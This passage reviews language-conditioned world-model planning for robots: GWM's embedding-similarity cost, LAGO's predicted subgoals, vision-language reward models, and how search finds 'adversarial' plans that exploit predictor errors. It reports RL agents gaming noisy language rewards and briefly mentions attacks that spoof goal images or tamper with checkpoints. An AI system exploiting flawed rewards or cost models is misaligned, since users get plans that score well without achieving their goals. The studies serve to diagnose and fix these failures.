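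The results also depend heavily on the embedding model. With real futures and the same 12 motions, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 93% and WeMM-Embedding-9B, from another developer, reached 88%. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding reached only 33%. Perception Encoder, an older kind of model that encodes text and images separately, never succeeded, which is worse than guessing. A planner that used either of the last two models would do poorly even with perfect prediction.

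Search benchmarks would not have revealed this. In *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embedding models, the 8-billion-parameter model is the best at finding videos from text, and the 2-billion-parameter version comes second. Finding the right video in a varied collection is evidently easier than ranking 12 clips of the same arm at the same table. An oracle test needs no trained predictor, so a designer can use it to choose an embedding model before training begins. The length of GWM's predicted clip (three seconds) and the number of frames (six) were set by running this test on the training tasks.

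### Changing what the predictor sees and predicts

The developers then varied the predictor while keeping the embedding model, the 12 motions and the cosine cost. The table gives success rates.

| Version | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | 92% | 87% |
| Predicts the final vector instead of the tokens | 92% | 61% |
| Reads actions as numbers through a learned encoder | 74% | 24% |
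| Generates a video, then encodes it | 15% | 17% |
| No predictor | 8% | 9% |

The second row, the "pooled target", skips the readout for predictions and estimates the 4,096-number vector directly. It did as well as GWM on familiar tasks and much worse on new ones, mainly because it put cubes on the wrong picture. A plausible reason is that predicting tokens makes the predictor learn where things are in each frame, while a single vector for the whole clip omits most of that information.

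Drawing the robot matters even more. When a learned module took the motions as numbers instead, success on unseen tasks fell to 24%, not far above the VLAs. The drawings also make it possible to switch robots. With an xArm6 arm drawn in place of the Franka, the same predictor succeeded in 83% of the unseen tasks without retraining.

For the fourth row, the developers trained DreamDojo, a video generation model, on the same demonstrations. Its videos looked realistic but didn't follow the commanded motions, so the 12 candidates got nearly the same score. This shows only that this model failed with this amount of data. Planning through generated video might still work, since a video that followed the commands accurately would have approached the conditions of the oracle test.

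The method in the last row scores the current image and the drawing without predicting anything. It did no better than chance, because the drawing shows where the arm goes but not where the cube ends up.

### Simulated trials, a real arm and three cubes

For tests outside WISER, the developers trained GWM on 74,604 recordings from Droid and about 35,000 simulated ones. The first test used a simulated table with a banana, a puzzle cube, a bowl and two colored bins. It included 14 instructions, such as "pick up the fruit" and "put the block into the box that has the color of grass", and each instruction had five trials.

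| System | How the user sets the goal | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | Instruction | 70 of 70 |
| TiPToP | Instruction | 66 of 70 |
| π0.5 | Instruction | 37 of 70 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Goal image | 25 of 70 |

TiPToP uses a large vision-language model to locate the objects and turn the instruction into a formal goal for a planner. The figure for π0.5 counts any pick that lifted the object by a centimeter, even if the robot then dropped it. By the other systems' standard, π0.5 succeeded in 7 trials.

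V-JEPA 2-AC chose among the same candidate motions as GWM, using its usual L1 distance. It succeeded in every trial with the bowl or the green bin as the target and in none of the others, as if it chose those two regardless of the goal image. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost, because V-JEPA 2-AC also had to predict long motions step by step, which is much harder than predicting the single short movements in its own trials.

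GWM's perfect score is closer to evidence from 14 decisions than from 70, because GWM usually chose the same object in all five repeats. All the trials also used one scene with one layout. The chosen object's similarity exceeded the runner-up's by at most 0.105, and by only 0.007 for the box with "the color of a tomato". From a camera on the opposite side, GWM chose the wrong object for "the yellow object" by 0.002 and scored 65 of 70. The developers picked the better camera after trying both, although averaging the two views also gave 70 of 70. They conclude only that GWM identifies objects reliably in this scene.

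On a real Franka arm, GWM completed 55 of 60 sub-tasks, 29 of 30 picks and 26 of 30 placements. TiPToP completed 52, which is not a meaningful difference. The instructions included "pick up the tool used to clean shoes" and "place it in the container made of paper". GWM chose the wrong object or container in two of its five failures, and the other three were failures of planning or execution. Because picks and placements are counted separately, the success rate for whole jobs would be lower, at about 84% if pick and placement failures were independent.

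The pushing test was harder. Three cubes stood around a closed gripper, and the instruction named one by its color. CEM searched for the point on the table that the fingertip should slide to, using five rounds of 30 candidates. In 153 of 300 trials (51%), the named cube moved at least 3 cm, and none of the other cubes moved in any trial. The cost therefore distinguished the named cube from the others but often failed to lead the search to an effective push.

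### What the proposals contribute

The pushing test is also the closest GWM comes to the open search that most latent planners use, and even there CEM had only two numbers to choose. In the pick-and-place trials, other software had already turned the problem into a short list:

| Decision | What makes it |
|---|---|
| Where the separate objects are | Depth camera and a clustering algorithm |
| Which grasps are possible | M2T2, a trained grasp sampler |
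| How to get there without a collision | cuRobo, a motion planner |
| Which object or container to use | GWM's cost |
| Which grasp to use on that object | M2T2's confidence, after a geometric check |

None of the proposal software uses the instruction. It supplies 16 motions spread over all the objects, and GWM averages the scores for each object before choosing one. The cost therefore determines which object to pick up but not how to hold it. Averaging over several motions can cancel some of the noise, which helps because the costs often differ by only a few hundredths. Since the proposal software supplies the motions, the 70 successes provide little evidence about whether the cost could guide a search through raw arm movements.

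Good proposals aren't enough, though. On WISER, the version without a predictor had the same 12 motions and performed at chance. The system needs the software to make every option workable and the cost function to choose among them.

GWM needs new motion proposals for each new skill. For a test with three cabinets, the developers supplied three motions that opened drawers and three that grasped objects on the table. GWM chose the right drawer for five of six instructions. It failed on "the smallest cabinet", scoring the middle one 0.022 higher than the correct one. For TiPToP, someone would have had to define the new skill in its symbolic language, whereas GWM needed only the motions.

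*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much learned proposals help. It uses a trained network to propose 128 motions that fit the instruction. A second network keeps the best eight, and a video world model predicts their results for a final ranking. When sampling-based MPC supplied the candidates instead, the overall score fell from 63 to 59 on familiar data sources and from 51 to 46 on new ones. The loss is modest, but the second network also takes the instruction as input and can discard poor samples before the world model evaluates them, a filter that GWM lacks.

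### Negation, quantity, position and side effects

Compressing a sentence into one vector can lose the relations between its words. If a sentence's vector were simply the sum of its words' vectors, "a red cube and a blue bowl" and "a blue cube and a red bowl" would get the same vector, and therefore the same similarity scores. Real embedding models do better, but Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CORE* that the one behind GWM still has trouble. It scored 79% on image captions in which a word had been replaced, but 56% when the same words had only swapped places.

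On a multiple-choice test of negation, it scored 39%, against 74% for the vision-language model it was built from, which can read an image and a caption together. The vector may encode the negation without it affecting the score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that encode text and images separately, and found that adding "not" shifted the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected this shift poorly. LeWorldModel had a similar fault, in that its embedding contained a block's angle but the distance hardly reflected it.

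Replacing cosine similarity with a reranker, a model that reads the instruction and the video together, might help with swapped captions but would make negation worse. Song and colleagues measured 82% on the swapped captions for the reranker that Li, Zhang and colleagues released with the embedding model. On negation it scored only 26%, lower than the embedding model.

GWM has been tested on very little negation. For "neither a toy nor a container", it chose the banana in all five trials, by one of its widest margins (0.094). A score that ignored "neither" and "nor" should have favored the puzzle cube or the bowl, so the cost handled this sentence correctly, but this is only one sentence in one scene.

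Instructions about quantity remain untested. Some WISER instructions involve arithmetic, such as putting a cube on "the results of 10 x 10", but the robot only has to find the picture of the number 100. No task requires it to move two blocks and leave the third. Such tasks could well be difficult. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people who caption images rarely mention counts, spatial relations or what is absent. They estimate that in one huge collection of web images, 1.7% of captions involve counting and 0.1% involve negation. The models they tested did poorly on these skills, and larger models and more data didn't solve the problem.

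The evidence on how well these similarity scores capture position is mixed. In *VidVec* (2026), changing a spatial relation in a video's caption had little effect on the caption's similarity to the video, although the test covered only 20 videos. Yet many WISER instructions identify a cube by its place in the row, such as "the cube directly to the left of orange", and GWM picked up the right cube in 99% of the unseen tasks. The goal vector may help because it combines the instruction with an image of the current scene. Still, telling the second cube from the third takes much less precision than measuring a distance. GWM's developers haven't tested instructions such as "5 cm to the left of the plate", and the failed pushes suggest that the cost would be too coarse for them.

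The wording of an instruction can also change the result. Splitting WISER's instructions, for example, produced a 14-point gain. In the drawer test, the developers averaged each score over five phrasings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can also give contradictory scores to the same motion after a paraphrase, so the problem isn't specific to cosine similarity.

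These tests mostly didn't measure side effects. An instruction to pick up the fruit doesn't mention the glass beside it, and a video in which the glass falls over could still match the instruction well. In the pick-and-place trials, the motion planner avoided collisions and success depended only on the named object, so the trials didn't test whether the cost would reject a plan that succeeded but did damage. The pushing trials did record whether other cubes moved, and none did, but a narrow fingertip sliding in a straight line was unlikely to disturb them.

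In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the user states such concerns separately from the goal, in a sentence that consists of "avoid the" and the name of an obstacle. In the paper's tests, the robot is allowed to collide with any object the sentence doesn't name, so the user has to think of each hazard in advance.

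## Turning an instruction into latent targets: LAGO

GWM compares every imagined future with the instruction, so its search depends on a similarity score between video and text. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* describes and tests LAGO, a system released in June 2026 that uses the instruction only to predict a series of target embeddings. The planner then measures ordinary distances to those targets in its own visual latent space.

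### One predictor for actions and instructions

LAGO uses the same frozen image encoder as DINO-WM, and a frozen text model turns the instruction into a vector, g. LAGO trains a single predictor, P, with about 15 million parameters. P estimates the next embedding from the current embedding and an action. It can also take the current embedding, an instruction and a completion fraction ρ, and estimate what the embedding should be once that fraction of the remaining task is done.

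Each use has its own loss:

L_action = ||P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}||²

L_subgoal = ||P(z_j, g, ρ) − z_k||², with ρ = (k − j)/(G − 1 − j)

The subgoal loss takes a frame j and a later frame k from a demonstration of G frames. If a demonstration has 21 frames, numbered 0 to 20, and training uses frames 5 and 11, then ρ = (11 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 0.4. Because ρ counts from the current frame, the planner doesn't need an estimate of how much of the task is already finished, and ρ = 1 always means the final frame.

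Only the action loss needs recorded actions. The subgoal loss needs just a video of the task and a sentence describing it. FF-JEPA also learned subgoals from videos, but without instructions.

Squared error could be a problem when demonstrators take different routes. If half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest error is the average of the two embeddings, which may not correspond to any real place.

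### A cost based on the closest approach

During planning, LAGO predicts K subgoals, s_1 to s_K, evenly spaced from ρ = 1/K to ρ = 1. It predicts each one directly from the current embedding, so errors don't build up from one subgoal to the next. CEM then looks for the ten-step action sequence with the lowest cost:

J = sum over k of λ^k m_k

m_k = −τ log( sum over h of exp(−d(z_h, s_k)/τ) )

Here d is the mean squared difference between an imagined embedding and a subgoal, and m_k is a soft minimum. When the temperature τ is close to zero, m_k equals the distance at the rollout's closest approach to subgoal k. A higher τ gives the other steps more influence. The factor λ can make later subgoals count for less, but λ was 1 in most tests.

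Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the subgoals are at 1 and 3, and λ = 1. Plan A passes through 1, 2 and 3. Its squared distances are 0, 1 and 4 to the first subgoal and 4, 1 and 0 to the second. Plan B goes to 2 and stays there, so all six of its squared distances are 1.

| Cost | Plan A | Plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach only | 0 | 2 | A |
| Soft minimum, τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.78 | A |
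| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −0.65 | −0.20 | A |
| Soft minimum, τ = 10 | −18.92 | −19.97 | B |
| Sum of all distances | 10 | 6 | B |

Plan A reaches both subgoals and plan B reaches neither, yet the plain sum ranks B higher because it penalizes A for being far from one subgoal while A visits the other. A low temperature avoids this, and LAGO uses τ = 0.001.

The cost ignores order, so a plan that visited 3, 2 and 1 would score the same as plan A. This probably matters little in practice, since the nearest subgoal is usually the easiest to reach first and LAGO predicts new subgoals every time it replans.

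### Getting around the water in Kingdom

LAGO was tested in four simulated environments, using about 50,000 recorded transitions, mostly from random actions, and 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions. The image-goal planners were trained on all of this data and could also use the demonstrators' actions, which LAGO ignored.

Kingdom, a grid world built for these tests, is the hardest navigation task. A knight has to carry out instructions such as "reach the left of the dragon". The walls, characters and water move in every episode, and stepping into water ends the episode, so a good route often has to curve.

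In the table, the image-goal planners received a picture of the finished task. GCBC is a policy that receives the same instructions as LAGO but imitates the demonstrators' actions instead of planning. In the last column, LAGO uses "oracle" subgoals instead of its own. These are pictures taken at equal intervals along the true shortest path.

| Task and distance | DINO-WM | Temporal straightening | HWM | GCBC | LAGO | LAGO, oracle subgoals |
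|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 35 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 115 | 10% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 6 steps | 29% | 78% | 11% | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 10 steps | 10% | 15% | 1% | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| Kingdom, 14 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| Kingdom, 18 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 39% |
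| Cube, 0.08 | 80% | 75% | 86% | 70% | 85% | 94% |
| Cube, 0.2 | 3% | 9% | 7% | 45% | 55% | 46% |
| Cube, 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 11% | 20% |

LeWorldModel did even worse, succeeding 20% of the time at the shortest TwoRoom distance and never at longer ones. These tests were unusually hard for the image-goal planners because every rollout covered only ten environment steps, compared with 25 in other tests of LeWorldModel, and every goal was at the full stated distance.

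LAGO's clearest advantage is on Kingdom at 10 and 14 steps. Imitation did just as well on TwoRoom, and it did better on Cube at the longest distance, even though the planners had a rule that automatically closed the gripper near the cube. LAGO may have done worse there because its predictor models grasping poorly.

The LAGO paper names subgoal quality as the main bottleneck on the longest Kingdom routes. That fits the 14-step result, where oracle subgoals recover 37 of the 61 points that LAGO loses. At 18 steps they recover only 31 of 92, so most of the failures there must have another cause, such as errors in the imagined rollouts.

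Training one predictor for both jobs may also have improved those rollouts. With oracle subgoals and the same cost, LAGO reached 76% at 14 steps and DINO-WM reached 46%, even though DINO-WM had trained on more recorded actions.

Language itself probably explains little of LAGO's lead over the image-goal planners. When LAGO predicted only the final state (K = 1), it failed every trial on TwoRoom at distance 155 and on Kingdom at 10 steps. Success rose to 92% on TwoRoom and 18% on Kingdom with two subgoals, and to 100% and 78% with five. So the gain comes from the intermediate targets, which LAGO learns from demonstrations. The cost function also matters, because success with five subgoals fell to 50% on TwoRoom and zero on Kingdom when the cost was a plain sum of distances.

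### Vision-language models as reward functions

The idea of using a pretrained model to score how well behavior matches a sentence predates both LAGO and GWM. It comes from reinforcement learning, where the score serves as a reward. Many early versions used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes several, including RoboCLIP, which compares a video of a whole attempt with a description of the task, and a version fine-tuned on Minecraft videos from YouTube.

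*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) used CLIP without fine-tuning. The reward was the cosine similarity between the current image and a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits, but never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. In MountainCar, training worked only after the researchers added realistic textures, presumably because CLIP had learned from photographs.

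*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later showed how noisy these scores can be. Pairs of trajectories and instructions still got high similarity scores after the trajectory was played backwards, the instruction was negated or the order of subtasks was swapped. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs. Across three environments, two such language rewards, tested separately, left agents on average 49% and 41% below agents rewarded for exploring. Agents with neither kind of reward scored only 28% below, so adding the language rewards made performance worse.

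Huang and colleagues also found that rewarding the wrong behavior does more damage than failing to reward the right behavior. This is a problem for planners, because searching for high-scoring plans favors those whose scores are higher than they should be.

Asking a vision-language model whether the robot succeeded doesn't remove the problem. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model answered yes too often, and that counting only answers with a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false successes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts, no judge exceeded 0.60. The judges tended to classify attempts as successes when the evidence was ambiguous.

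Newer models still have trouble noticing setbacks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 real-robot videos. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate at telling from two frames whether the robot had made or lost progress, caught only 36% of the losses. Final scores were more useful, since the best evaluators could usually pick the most complete of several attempts, which is close to what the embedding model has to do in GWM.

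It is also hard to tell which training methods have helped. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025), an earlier paper by several of LAGO's developers, compared reward models using the same base model, data and tests. In that comparison, a simple triplet loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes mismatched ones apart, beat more elaborate recent methods.

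### True dynamics with a noisy score

The LAGO paper compares its method with planners that used vision-language rewards as their cost. These planners had a large advantage because the simulator computed the exact result of every candidate plan, and the reward model scored the resulting images. The rewards came from LIV, a reward model trained on robot data, and PE-Core, a general image and text encoder.

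| Planner | Dynamics | Kingdom, 6 steps | Scene (drawer, window and cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core | Exact | 6% | 0% |
| LIV | Exact | 9% | 13% |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | Exact | 53% | 49% |
| LAGO | Learned | 97% | 55% |

The Kingdom result is strong evidence against these rewards. The goal was six steps away and the rollouts were ten steps long, so a planner with an accurate score should have found it. On Scene, LAGO's lead over the fine-tuned LIV could be due to chance.

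The comparison leaves out the kind of model that GWM uses. PE-Core also failed in GWM's oracle test, where GWM's own embedding model did well. LAGO's result therefore shows that some shared spaces are poor guides for planning, but not that all are.

Robo-Dopamine, a larger reward model, was too slow to include. It took 0.45 seconds per image, so scoring the 30,000 imagined steps of one CEM search would take almost four hours. The developers instead measured how well each model's scores followed the order of frames in expert episodes. For "Lock the window", the rank correlation was 0.97 for LAGO and 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine. This is weak evidence because, as Liang and colleagues point out about this type of measure, a score that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect 1. LAGO also learned its subgoals from the timing of frames in demonstrations, which gives it an advantage on this test.

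### Labeled demonstrations or a borrowed space

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model* (GWM), object that LAGO needs thousands of demonstrations with instructions for each environment. GWM needs video and robot motion, sometimes only a little of each, but no instructions. Trained on only 144 demonstrations from half of WISER's categories, it solved 72% of the unseen tasks, compared with 87% for the full version.

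However, GWM depends on what its embedding model can distinguish. When that model ranked the middle cabinet above the smallest one, better predictions might not have fixed the mistake. A designer could rephrase the instruction, move the camera or switch embedding models, but each change might introduce new errors. With LAGO, the designer can collect more demonstrations for the cases it gets wrong.

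LAGO's targets can also be more precise. Its instructions for Cube give coordinates, such as "Move the cube to position [0.425, -0.100]", and the predictor learns what the scene looks like when the cube is there. Nobody has shown that GWM's similarity score can handle instructions like this. But coordinates are not everyday language, and training a LAGO model only on them would not teach it what "the fruit" means.

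Training on videos of other robots can make LAGO less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. A version trained on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, had to predict each task's final state from its instruction. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the right final state than to about eight alternatives from the same scene. Accuracy was 100% with the original wording but 79% with new wording. Adding 310,000 video clips of other robots, with instructions but no actions, raised accuracy on the new wording to 90%, and a larger predictor reached 95%. No robot acted on these predictions, so the effect on planning is unknown.

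### Habits in the demonstrations

The Kingdom instructions name a destination and don't mention water. LAGO's subgoals can still lead around the water because the experts in the demonstrations went around it. The user gets a safety limit without stating it. Neither a goal photograph nor a similarity score provides this.

LAGO's cost has no term for water, so the limit is only as reliable as the subgoals. A plan that steps into water between two subgoals has a higher cost only if the later subgoals are then predicted to be unreachable. A guardrail of the kind LeCun proposed would penalize the step itself.

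The subgoal loss also can't distinguish precautions from incidental habits in the demonstrations. If demonstrators always carried cups around the left side of a table because a chair stood on the right, the subgoals would go left even after the chair was gone. If they walked close to a heater that happened to be off, the subgoals would pass close to it when it was on. Adding "keep away from the heater" to the instruction would help only if LAGO had learned from demonstrations how that request changes behavior.

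## Plans that lower the predicted cost without reaching the goal

A plan can have a predicted cost near zero and still not achieve what the user wants. In an embedding space, this kind of goal misspecification takes four forms, and each needs a different fix.

| What is wrong | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal input describes the wrong thing | The goal photograph shows the cup on the wrong shelf | A corrected photograph fixes the result |
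| The distance ranks states wrongly | A spot behind the wall scores better than the doorway | The ranking stays wrong when the cost uses real outcomes |
| The search finds actions for which the predictor is wrong | The model predicts that the agent gets through the door, but it ends up on the wrong side of the wall | The ranking improves when the cost uses real outcomes |
| The cost omits something that matters | The arm passes over a hot stove on its way to the cup | The final state is right, but the user objects to how the robot got there |

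The planner has to choose a plan before the real outcomes are known, so it minimizes the cost of predicted ones. An error in the predictor therefore changes the objective the planner optimizes. Such errors can be counted as misspecification in this sense, though that stretches the term, because the cost may work well on real outcomes.

An attacker can also redirect a planner by altering its goal image or tampering with the model checkpoint. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered images lowered LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T from 87% to 32%. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) identifies encoders that resist such changes as the key defense.

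### Scoring real outcomes

A plan can fail because the cost was wrong or because the search missed a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated these cases using tasks with a known solution, which they scored with the planner's own cost. If the solution had a lower cost than every candidate the search had tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise the cost, as calculated from predictions, was at fault.

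On Push-T, CEM with DINO-WM failed 34 of 96 episodes. In 29 of those, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than the plan CEM found, so more search could help. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it failed 67 of 112 episodes, and the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's plan.

To find out why, the team scored real outcomes using images from the simulator, as in GWM's oracle test. The known solutions had a real cost of zero because the team had used them to create the goals, but their predicted cost was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans CEM chose. When the team compared a successful and a failed plan for the same task, the successful one had the lower cost 98% of the time with real outcomes and 25% of the time with predicted ones. The search was therefore going wrong because of the model's predictions rather than the distance used to score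 them.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran a similar test on LeWorldModel, with 300 candidates from each of 64 starting states per task. Computing the cost from real outcomes instead of predicted ones raised its rank correlation with physical distance from the goal from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T, and from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher. On Cube the correlation stayed near zero, as it did with four other kinds of world model, so better prediction alone wouldn't fix the ranking there. But all the candidates came from the last round of a CEM search, so they may have been quite similar, and the cost could still distinguish between very different outcomes.

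These tests require a simulator, or a robot that can return to the same starting state hundreds of times. They also can't detect a wrong goal photograph or a safety term missing from the cost, because the distance and the predictions can both be perfect in those cases. A person has to check the result to catch these errors.

### How a longer search can lose a good plan

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* examines the prediction errors in detail. The title refers to a known problem with image classifiers. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may look nothing like a cat. A planner similarly adjusts actions until the model predicts success. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, the paper calls the plan genuine if it succeeds when executed and adversarial if it fails.

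To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran each planner once per problem and executed its current plan after every round of search, always from the same start. The adversarial rate is the percentage of problems solved after at least one round for which the final plan failed. On Wall, a task with two rooms and a door, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 of 148 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of those 122. Its adversarial rate was therefore 52%, and its final success rate was 39%.

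The researchers tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, all with publicly released models. Seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six were at 8% or less. The low rates may mean little, because a planner gets up to 30 chances to solve each problem and may solve a borderline one by luck.

The costs are better evidence of a real effect. On Wall, Cube and TwoRoom, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, while the true cost stopped falling early or began to rise. Success on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Success fell much less on Cube (from 68% to 64%) and TwoRoom (from 80% to 77%).

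The search goes wrong because it runs out of real improvements. At round 10 on Wall, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. By round 20 only 44% was, so CEM was choosing its elites mostly by the model's errors.

An earlier paper, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found practically no gap between predicted and true cost for CEM, and concluded that CEM was more robust to model errors than gradient-based planning. But it measured this on PointMaze, where the newer paper also found an adversarial rate of zero. The two papers' measurements agree, but they don't show that CEM is as robust in other environments.

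Wall is also atypical, because in its released training data the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. DINO-WM therefore learned the wrong effect for its actions, and CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. They found no such data error behind the 47% rate on Reacher or the 16% rate on Cube.

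The model's own predictions are of little use for detecting these failures. On problems that CEM had already solved, the predicted cost was no better than chance at predicting whether a later plan still worked. Checking whether the predicted final state resembled the training data didn't help either, because the search had already found actions whose predicted final state looked like a real arrival at the goal.

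### The round-trip check

The actions contain information that the predicted ending doesn't. If a plan tells the agent to move far to the right but the predicted states show only a short move, something is wrong. The round-trip check uses a small inverse-dynamics network, g, to look for such mismatches:

1. The world model predicts the states that a candidate plan would lead to.
2. For each pair of consecutive predicted states, g estimates the total of the actions between them.
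3. The planner compares this estimate with the total of the planned actions and adds a penalty for the difference.

The average penalty over the H steps of the plan, and the new cost, are:

r = average over t of || g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − sum(a_t) ||²

new cost = predicted cost + β × (spread of predicted costs / spread of r) × r

The spreads are standard deviations across the candidates in one round. Their ratio puts the penalty on the same scale as the cost, and the designer chooses β.

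The check compares total actions because these world models predict only one state for every five actions. Suppose an agent moves 5 units to the right. It could have made five moves of 1, or one move of 5 and then stood still, and the states before and after would be the same. If a network guesses five moves of 1 but the plan was a single move of 5, a squared penalty on individual actions would be 4² + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, although nothing is wrong with the plan. A squared penalty on totals would be zero. But if a plan's actions total 10 and the predicted states show a move of 5, the penalty on totals is 25. In TwoRoom, a network could recover the totals almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average would.

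The table shows success without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate comes from the average plan and the success rates from a sampled one.

| World model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
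| LeWorldModel, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

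The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time. It helps most where adversarial plans are common but can do harm where they are rare, as it did for JEPA-WM on Push-T. A designer should therefore first measure how often plans are adversarial, which takes about 50 problems and a way to execute the plans.

The main exception is Reacher, where nearly half of the solved problems were lost but the check added only four points. Reacher's actions are joint torques, and the effect of five torques depends on more than their total.

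Replanning already fixes some bad plans, but on Cube the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%. On Wall, the check made almost no difference (88% and 89%), because the standard set-up stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse.

The check probably also misses errors that don't involve the robot's own movement. Suppose the model predicts that a gripper lifts a cube, but the gripper would miss the cube by a few millimeters. The predicted arm movement matches the planned actions, so the penalty could be small even though the cube stays on the table. The check also doesn't help if the predictions are right but the distance is wrong.

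The researchers compared several other remedies on Wall, using CEM and DINO-WM:

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Twice as many rounds of search | 28% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round, chosen in hindsight | 56% |
| Penalizing disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Penalizing mismatches in individual actions | 64% |
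| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correcting the training data and fine-tuning the model | 82% |

The penalty on individual actions, which follows an earlier method called ACID, helped on Wall when the planner searched only once, but with replanning it lowered success from 88% to 76%. On Cube, limiting the actions left the adversarial rate unchanged at 16%. Almost all the actions were already within the normal range, and the model mispredicted the effect of combining them.

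### Searching only among familiar actions

A planner can avoid generating suspicious plans instead of penalizing them. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one network both to predict embeddings and to propose actions. The network learns the distribution of recorded actions given recent images, the goal image and the number of steps left. The planner samples a batch of action sequences from this distribution and improves each with a few steps of gradient descent. A small penalty keeps the improved plans close to the original proposals.

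LeWAM then chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, using the same squared distance as LeWorldModel. It can still choose a plan whose predicted cost is too low, but it has fewer chances to find one.

Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of trials and LeWorldModel with CEM in 50.9%. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46% and LeWorldModel with CEM 11%, although LeWAM's success rate ranged from 82% on Cube to 3% on a button puzzle. LeWAM also planned about 32 times faster.

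Much of this success came from imitation. LeWAM averaged 87% on four of the tasks when it executed its proposals without planning. Planning added 15 points on Push-T. The proposals also had the advantage of using the number of steps left, which LeWorldModel's cost doesn't take into account.

Fu and colleagues also corrected the usual success test for Cube, which often counts a trial as a success even when the arm does nothing. This flaw inflated Sommer and Schilling's results. Requiring both the gripper and the cube to be in the right place cut the success rate of an arm that does nothing from 43% to 3% for goals 25 steps away. The Cube results for the round-trip check probably include some of these false successes, since they use the released evaluation.

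*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, from NVIDIA, that is also called LeWAM. The researchers trained a policy that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. Their planner searches over the noise instead of the actions, so every candidate is something the policy could produce, and it scores candidates by plain distance to a goal embedding. When the planner searched over raw actions instead, every model they tested succeeded only 3% to 8% of the time. They had only about 200 human demonstrations per task, which probably left the predictors inaccurate for most actions outside those demonstrations.

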